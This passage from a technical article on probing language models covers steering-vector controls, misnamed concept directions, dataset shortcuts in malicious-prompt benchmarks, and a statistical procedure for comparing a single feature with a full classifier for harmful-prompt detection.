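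The strongest vectors they added were half as long as a typical activation, much larger than the natural changes in the birth-year test. Steering with vectors this large shows that a direction can influence a model, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Random directions are a useful control. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B away from harmful concepts during jailbreak attacks, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of matched strength produced about a third of that drop, lowering the score to 0.377. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random directions had almost no effect, while the concept vectors lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201.

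### Whether the direction represents the concept it is named after

Researchers name a direction after the labels they used to compute it, but many neighbouring directions would classify the same examples almost as well. Suppose the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine similarity of 0.94, the noise is equal in every direction, and the means of empathetic and other texts differ only along the empathy vector. If projecting onto the empathy vector separates the two classes with $d' = 3$, projecting onto the warmth vector separates them with $d' = 0.94 \times 3 = 2.82$. The AUROCs are 0.983 and 0.977. Few test sets are large enough for such a small difference to show that one of the vectors is misnamed.

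Scherbakov and colleagues found that two vectors can both classify well while pointing in quite different directions. They computed one vector from each of two independent sets of stories, with eight stories for each side of a concept pair. The vectors separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model, but the median cosine similarity between the two vectors was only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC was at least 0.985 and the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

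More data can make a direction stable, but the direction may still depend on where the data came from. Two language models wrote the stories. Vectors computed from one model's stories classified the other model's stories with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, but vectors computed from the two sets of stories had a cosine similarity of only about 0.87. Part of each vector therefore depended on which model wrote the stories, or on how that model portrayed the concept.

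A vector also depends on the examples it is computed against. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a vector for calm, computed against the average of many other emotions, mostly points from negative to positive feeling, because most of those emotions are negative. A vector computed against anxiety would measure something closer to calm. They therefore define each vector by a pair of opposites, and generate the two stories in each pair with the same characters and situation so that other differences cancel.

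Scherbakov and colleagues searched samples of 128,000 chat conversations and 128,000 web texts for passages with extreme scores, and had a language model check whether the marked passages expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in each of three model families, and between 920 and 953 had at least 64. The vectors are clearly related to their names, but these examples don't rule out that passages about a related concept would score just as high. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

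Misnaming is most likely when another property goes along with the label in the training data. Suppose all the harmful prompts are casual and all the harmless ones are formal. Let harmfulness shift an activation by $+u$ or $-u$ from a common baseline, and let casual or formal style shift it by $+v$ or $-v$. The mean-difference direction is then $u + v$. A harmful prompt in formal style has a shift of $u - v$, so its score is

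$$(u-v)\cdot(u+v) = |u|^2 - |v|^2.$$

The direction classifies a harmful formal prompt or a harmless casual one by whichever property, harmfulness or style, moves activations further. If style moves them twice as far, with $|u| = 1$ and $|v| = 2$, the harmful formal prompt scores −3 and the harmless casual one scores +3. This calculation holds for any angle between $u$ and $v$, and approximately for heavily penalised probes, because their directions approach the mean difference. On prompts like those in the training set, the direction works well and would probably match a full classifier, since distinguishing the two properties doesn't improve accuracy there.

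Public collections of malicious prompts contain shortcuts of this kind. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained logistic probes to detect attacks and harmful requests in 18 data sets totaling 105,000 prompts. Six of the data sets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any feature that identified one of these data sets also predicted the label. A classifier on SAE latents correctly identified the data set a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

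Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same data sets, with a test that leaves one whole data set out of training at a time. For a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Under the normal model, this means the separation fell from about 3.75 to 1.91. In three other models the AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165. Some data sets contained only one class, but accuracy also fell on one that was half malicious, from 94.5% on its official test split to 69.1% when Fomin left the data set out of training.

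To find the latents responsible, Fomin refitted the classifier several times, leaving out a different data set each time, and recorded the smallest fraction of its original weight that each latent kept. Fomin counted a latent as a shortcut if it kept less than half. Of the 50 most heavily weighted latents in each model, 28% were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. Other reasonable thresholds gave figures from 14% to 56%.

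An L2-penalised classifier can also redistribute weight among similar latents when its training data change, so a latent may lose weight without being a shortcut. However, the latents that kept their weight did separate malicious from benign prompts better and fire more consistently across data sets, which supports the measure.

Removing the 14 shortcut latents found in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Fomin attributes this to redundancy, with other latents making up for the missing ones, and so does not claim that these 14 caused the poor results on new data sets. Deleting a few latents is a poor test of whether the classifier depends on what they detect, as with the ten copies of one signal.

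Fomin also removed the 16 directions that best identified the source data set from the raw activations. Overall accuracy on unfamiliar data sets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only about 0.02. The effect varied widely, from a 21-point rise on one data set of indirect attacks to a 34-point fall on another. If the directions had contained only shortcuts, removing them should have improved overall accuracy. Some of them evidently also help to detect attacks, so a probe's direction can contain both a shortcut and part of the concept it is supposed to measure.

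## How to find out why one feature matches the full classifier

When one feature matches or beats the full classifier, the cause may be redundancy, a badly chosen penalty, too few training examples or a mistake in the comparison. It makes sense to look for mistakes first, because a biased comparison would distort the results of every later test.

A made-up data set can illustrate the procedure. It has 1,000 features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Ten features respond to violent wording in a request. Each of the ten has a separation of 2, and any two of them have a within-class correlation of 0.9. An eleventh feature responds to requests for secrecy, has a separation of 1.5 and is uncorrelated with the rest. The other 989 are noise. The best weighted sum of the features has an AUROC of 0.966.

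A researcher who knows none of this trains on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and tests on 500 of each. The best single feature scores 0.921, while the full classifier, fitted by minimizing squared error with almost no L2 penalty, scores 0.899. All the figures in this example are averages calculated with large-sample approximations, so results from a real data set would vary around them.

### Choose the feature on training data only

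If a researcher picks the best feature using the same examples that measure its score, luck inflates the score. With $n$ examples per class, the AUROC of a pure-noise feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}},$$

which is 0.058 for $n = 50$. The largest of 1,000 independent normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best of 1,000 noise features therefore has an expected AUROC of about $0.5 + 3.24 \times 0.058 = 0.69$ on the data used to choose it. For 24,576 noise features the figure is 0.74. With 500 examples per class, the best of 1,000 still reaches 0.56.

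This bias can create a false tie, because it raises the single feature's score but not the score of a full classifier tested on fresh data. It also affects short lists of features. scikit-learn's guide *Common pitfalls* gives an example with 200 examples, random labels and 10,000 random features. Choosing the best 25 features on all the data before splitting it into training and test sets gave a test accuracy of 0.76, while choosing them on the training set alone gave 0.5.

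*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes this error and a milder one, in which researchers rank features on the training data but use the validation data to decide how many to keep, which makes the validation score slightly too high. Using the validation data to choose a layer or a penalty has the same effect. In cross-validation, which rotates the test set through the data, researchers can avoid this by repeating every choice inside each training fold and using the held-out fold only for the final score.

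In the example, the best noise feature would reach about 0.63 on the 200 training prompts, far below the violence features. Choosing the highest-scoring of the ten violence features inflates its training score by about 0.01. Selection bias therefore can't explain the result, and it doesn't affect the test score of 0.921.

Other mistakes make the full classifier look better than it is. If rewrites of one prompt appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise them. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) checked for memorisation with a control task in which each word gets a random label. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. By this measure, the probe that was usually more accurate also memorised more. Keeping all versions of a prompt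 in the same set removes much of this advantage.

### Compare both classifiers on the same test examples

Some test prompts are hard for both classifiers and some are easy for both, so the classifiers' scores rise and fall together from one test set to another. A paired comparison, such as the bootstrap, removes this shared variation. The researcher draws a new test set from the old one with replacement, calculates both AUROCs on it, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% interval for the difference in AUROC. If the prompts come in groups, such as several rewrites of one question, the researcher should draw whole groups.

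In the example, the full classifier scores 0.023 below the single feature. If the researcher tested them on separate sets of 500 prompts per class, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.047 to 0.002, which includes zero. When both are tested on the same prompts, the interval runs from −0.038 to −0.008, which excludes zero, so the full classifier is worse than one of its own inputs.

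It is better to decide before testing how large a difference would matter, say 0.01, and to claim a match only if the whole interval for the difference lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Including zero is not enough, because with a small test set the interval can include zero even when the difference is large.

A bootstrap on the test set doesn't measure variation in training. To measure that, the researcher can repeat the whole comparison with different training samples, giving both classifiers the same split each time. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the splits can differ without the researcher noticing. If the splitting function receives a random-number generator instead of a fixed seed, it produces new folds on every call, which makes fold-by-fold differences between classifiers meaningless. For comparisons over many tasks, Antverg and Belinkov used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test,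 which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether they favour one side.

### Check for a ceiling

When two classifiers have AUROCs near 1, a small gap between them can mean a large difference in how many harmful prompts they catch. For example, under the normal model, AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to separations of 3.29 and 4.37. If a safety team sets each classifier's threshold so that one harmless prompt in a thousand triggers a false alarm, the first catches 58% of harmful prompts and the second catches 90%.

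When both AUROCs exceed about 0.98, the researcher should compare detection rates at the false-alarm rate the application allows, or find harder test prompts. Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires a large test set, because with 500 harmless prompts, a rate of one in a thousand corresponds to half a prompt.

A ceiling can also lie well below 1 if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong, and that the errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores among prompts of the same true class. A classifier with a true AUROC of $A$ will then have a measured AUROC of

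$$0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)(A - 0.5).$$

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores only 0.90 accuracy, and a true gap of 0.05 between two classifiers shrinks to 0.04. If 25% are wrong, the same gap shrinks to 0.025. So if two classifiers tie at 0.85, it is worth relabelling a sample of the test set by hand, starting with the prompts that both get wrong.

In the example, the labels are correct and the scores are around 0.9, so there is no ceiling.

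### Vary the penalty and the size of the training sample

The next step is to fit the full classifier at penalties spanning several orders of magnitude and choose one inside the training folds. If the best value lies at the end of the range, the range was too narrow. If a weaker penalty improves the full classifier, the original penalty was too strong and weight spreading is the likely cause. If a stronger penalty improves it, the original fit suffered from estimation error.

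Training accuracy can't show why one feature matches the full classifier. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained unpenalised probes for 148 visual concepts on an image-recognition network, with 50 examples per class. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were images, but accuracy on new images averaged 81%.

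In the example, a very strong penalty raises the full classifier from 0.899 to 0.935, which puts it 0.014 ahead of the single feature, with a paired interval from 0.007 to 0.021. The original loss came from overfitting. The classifier is still well below the 0.966 that the features allow, but the researcher doesn't know that figure and might conclude from the small lead that the other features are nearly redundant.

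A learning curve can correct this impression. The researcher trains on, say, a quarter, a half and all of the examples, always testing on the same prompts, and looks at whether the full classifier is still improving at the end. For the made-up data the curve can continue as far as we like:

| Training prompts per class | Best single feature | Full classifier, tuned penalty | Full classifier, no penalty |
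| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.899 |
| 500 | 0.921 | 0.943 | close to 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.871 |
| 10,000 | 0.921 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

As training data is added, the single feature's performance stays level while the tuned classifier's keeps improving, which indicates estimation error. If the other features were redundant, both would stay level.

The last column shows why the penalty needs tuning again at each size. Without a penalty, the classifier gets worse as the sample grows until there are as many training examples as features, then recovers. A researcher who tried only 100 and 500 prompts per class without a penalty would conclude that more data was harmful. Also, if scikit-learn's $C$ is held constant, the effective penalty weakens as the sample grows, so an improvement could come from either the extra data or the weaker penalty.

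### Add features in ranked and random order

Plotting performance against the number of features, $k$, shows how widely the information is spread across the features. The researcher draws one curve for the top $k$ features, ranked on the training data, and another for $k$ random features.

In the example, the ranked curve rises only from 0.921 with one feature to 0.930 with ten, because the top ten are the violence features. Adding the secrecy feature at $k = 11$ raises the AUROC to 0.964. It then falls towards 0.935 as noise features are added. A researcher who stopped at ten would see only redundancy, as in the GPT-2 audit. Since eleven features do much better than all 1,000, most of the remaining features must be adding error.

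The random curve stays low at first because, nine times out of ten, a random set of ten features contains none of the eleven informative ones and does no better than guessing. The information is therefore concentrated in a few features, which the ranking places at the top. If random sets did almost as well as ranked ones, the information would be widespread, and the top-ranked features would not be special.

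*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* gives an example of the widespread kind. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers by two Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice data sets. One method they tested, adapted from earlier work called HalluSAE, selects 100 SAE latents according to how directly each one pushes the model towards the right or the wrong answer. An L1-penalised classifier then uses these latents to predict whether the answer will be wrong, with an average test AUROC of 0.775. As a control, they drew 100 active latents at random ten times, and these sets averaged 0.761.

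Random latents therefore achieved about 95% of the improvement over guessing. Without the control, 0.775 might have looked like evidence that the method had found the latents responsible for errors. The two averages don't show whether the remaining 0.014 improvement is reliable. The control also tests only selecting latents by their push on the answer. Selecting them by predictive value might have beaten random selection by more.

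The random latents may have done so well because many latents carry information about format and topic. In the audit, 679 of the 711 latents that received a non-zero weight were in the top fifth for dependence on the answer letter, the prompt template, the order of the answers or the text, in every setting where the classifier used them. A stricter control would use random latents that fire about as often as the selected ones. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues intervened on single latents in the same study, the HalluSAE latents had a median firing rate of 58%, compared with about 0.1% for the random ones.

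Randomly chosen features can perform well together without being redundant, because a hundred features could each contribute a little separate information. If performance keeps rising as the random sets grow, the features are complementary, and if it levels off early, they probably overlap.

The ranked and random curves are comparable only if they use the same type of classifier. Antverg and Belinkov showed this with 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual model with 768 neurons per layer. They paired two classifiers with three rankings, the reverse of each ranking, and a random order. In almost half of the combinations, the top-ranked neurons beat random ones and random ones beat the bottom-ranked. In the rest, the classifiers differed more than the rankings did, so one classifier with random or even bottom-ranked neurons could outperform the other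 with its own top-ranked neurons.

They also found that a linear classifier restricted to a few neurons did better when another method ranked the neurons than when they were ranked by the classifier's own weights. The other method added neurons one at a time, choosing the one that helped most given those already chosen. Weight spreading could be part of the reason.

### Test what the other features add to the best one

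A more direct test keeps the best feature in the classifier and checks whether the others improve it. The researcher fits a linear probe that penalises the weight on every feature except the best one, and tunes the strength of that penalty. A very strong penalty leaves only the best feature, so spreading weight across the others cannot make the classifier worse than that feature alone. In software that applies the same penalty to every weight, multiplying the standardised best feature by 1,000 has nearly the same effect, because the feature then needs a weight only a thousandth as large.

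In the example, this raises the AUROC from 0.921 to about 0.929, with a paired interval for the gain of 0.002 to 0.013, so the other features do add something. The gain is small because 989 noise features are added along with the useful ones. Adding only the secrecy feature would raise the AUROC to 0.961.

To find that feature, the researcher can subtract from each feature the part that the best feature predicts within a class, then rank the features by the gap that remains. The secrecy feature's gap is more than ten standard errors from zero, while the gaps for the other violence features are only about three, as is the gap for the noise feature with the largest gap. The secrecy feature ranks first on this measure, up from eleventh in the original ranking.

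If the test shows no improvement, the other features may be redundant or the sample may be too small to learn how to use them. Repeating the test with more examples, or with a short list of candidate features, helps distinguish these two explanations.

The test measures what statisticians call conditional importance, which is how much a variable helps once the others are known. Marginal importance is how closely a variable tracks the outcome by itself. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, explain the difference with a study of hospitals. Hospitals with more surgical complications also had more deaths, but the association disappeared among patients who were similarly ill. Complication rates therefore help to predict deaths by themselves, but add little once we know how ill the patients were.

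The usual way to measure a variable's importance is to shuffle its values among the examples and see how much accuracy drops. Strobl and colleagues point out that shuffling breaks the variable's link to the other variables as well as its link to the outcome, and that breaking the link to the other variables can lower accuracy by itself. They propose shuffling a variable only among examples with similar values of the variables it correlates with, which mostly preserves its link to them.

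A simulation with twelve variables compared ordinary and conditional shuffling in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Four of the variables correlated at 0.9, and one of those four had no effect on the outcome. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated variables. Conditional shuffling reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The same idea gives a significance test for a probe. The researcher sorts the training prompts by the best feature's score, divides them into narrow bands, and shuffles the rows of all the other features together within each band. They then refit the classifier and measure its improvement over the best feature alone. Repeating the shuffle and refit a few hundred times gives the range of improvements to expect if the other features add nothing. The researcher can then compare the real improvement with that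 range.

*On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* notes that giving high importance to a variable with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", because marginal and conditional importance are different concepts. Marginal importance is useful for finding any feature that detects violence, while conditional importance is useful for deciding whether to add a feature to a working detector.

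### Find the correlated groups and remove them whole

Within-class correlations, computed after subtracting each class's mean, can show which features overlap. Small samples also produce some correlations by chance. With 1,000 features (499,500 pairs) and 100 prompts per class, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.34. The violence features correlate at 0.9, well above this, so they stand out as a group.

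Removing features one at a time would miss the importance of a group of correlated features. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest to diagnose breast cancer with 97% accuracy. Shuffling any single feature lowers accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, so no feature appears important. The example then clusters the features by correlation, keeps one per cluster and refits the model, which is still 97% accurate. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) similarly reports that two perfectly correlated features each receive half of the pair's importance.

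Shuffling a group of features and removing it are also different tests. The table shows both for the example, starting from the ideal classifier, which has an AUROC of 0.966. The middle column shows the result of shuffling the group's values across the whole test set while keeping the weights fixed. The last column shows the result of removing the group and giving the classifier new ideal weights.

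| Features tested | AUROC after shuffling | AUROC after removal and refitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One violence feature | 0.964 | 0.966 |
| All ten violence features | 0.677 | 0.856 |
| Secrecy feature | 0.865 | 0.931 |

The violence features matter more than anything else as a group, although no single one matters. Shuffling their values lowers the AUROC further than removing them and refitting, because the classifier still gives weight to the shuffled values, which act as noise. Shuffling measures how much this classifier depends on a group, while refitting measures whether a classifier of the same type can do as well without it.

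The two measures can disagree completely. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation with three groups of ten features, where the second group was almost a copy of the first and the third was independent. Shuffling the first group raised the model's squared error by 2.64. Removing it and refitting changed the error by −0.01, because the refitted model could use the second group instead. A model that used only the first group reduced the error by 3.93 compared with guessing the mean. A group that predicts well alone but can be removed without raising the error is redundant given the other features.

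They also built models up one group at a time. Over 100 random subsamples, the first choice was split almost evenly between the two copied groups (46 and 54). The second choice was always the independent group, and adding it reduced the error from 1.2 to 0.2. If a probe's "best" feature changes from sample to sample while the score stays the same, that suggests the chosen features are near-copies of each other.

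When adding other features to the best one doesn't improve the classifier, the others may carry the same signal or none at all. Removing the best feature and its group, then refitting the classifier, helps tell these cases apart. If the score falls to 0.5, the other features were irrelevant. If it hardly changes, the remaining features carry the signal too, and the correlation threshold missed some members of the group.

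### Decide which classifier to use

The single feature is the better choice if it matches a tuned full classifier within the margin set in advance, the scores are not at a ceiling, and the other features add nothing. It is also a reasonable temporary choice when labels are scarce and the learning curve is still rising, although a short ranked list of features may be better. In the example, eleven features score 0.964, compared with 0.921 for one and 0.935 for all 1,000.

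The full classifier is worth keeping if the other features improve on the best one enough to matter at the intended false-alarm rate. This is likely when there are several kinds of harmful prompts, because one feature may detect only some of them. Keeping every feature also makes sense when some are near-copies that don't all fail on the same prompts, because the others may still work when one fails.

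Neither a single feature nor a fitted probe is safe to use without a test on prompts from new sources. A single feature can be too narrow, like the "living room" latent that missed the phrase in French, and a fitted probe can depend on correlations that change. Two classifiers can also score similarly while detecting different things. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected horse-free images that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to recognise those images. The second probe's training data included no horses labelled as horses, yet such probes averaged 74% accuracy on the original concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. Testing on harmless prompts that contain things usually found alongside harm would expose this kind of error in either classifier.

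The table lists the pattern of results that points to each explanation. Several explanations can apply at once. In the example, redundancy explains why ten violence features are hardly better than one, and estimation error explains why the full classifier uses the secrecy feature so little.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The single feature's score drops when the choice is made inside the training folds | Selection bias | Discard the original comparison and repeat it |
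| Both AUROCs are near 1, or near the limit set by wrong labels, and a gap appears at low false-alarm rates or after relabelling | Ceiling | Use a harder or cleaner test set |
| The full classifier overtakes the single feature when the penalty is weaker | Excessive penalty | Keep the full classifier with a tuned penalty |
| The full classifier improves with a stronger penalty or more training data, or a short ranked list beats the full set | Estimation error | Use the single feature or the short list until more labels are available |
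| The tuned full classifier stays level with the single feature as the sample grows, nothing improves on the best feature, and removing that feature and refitting costs little | Redundancy | Use the single feature |
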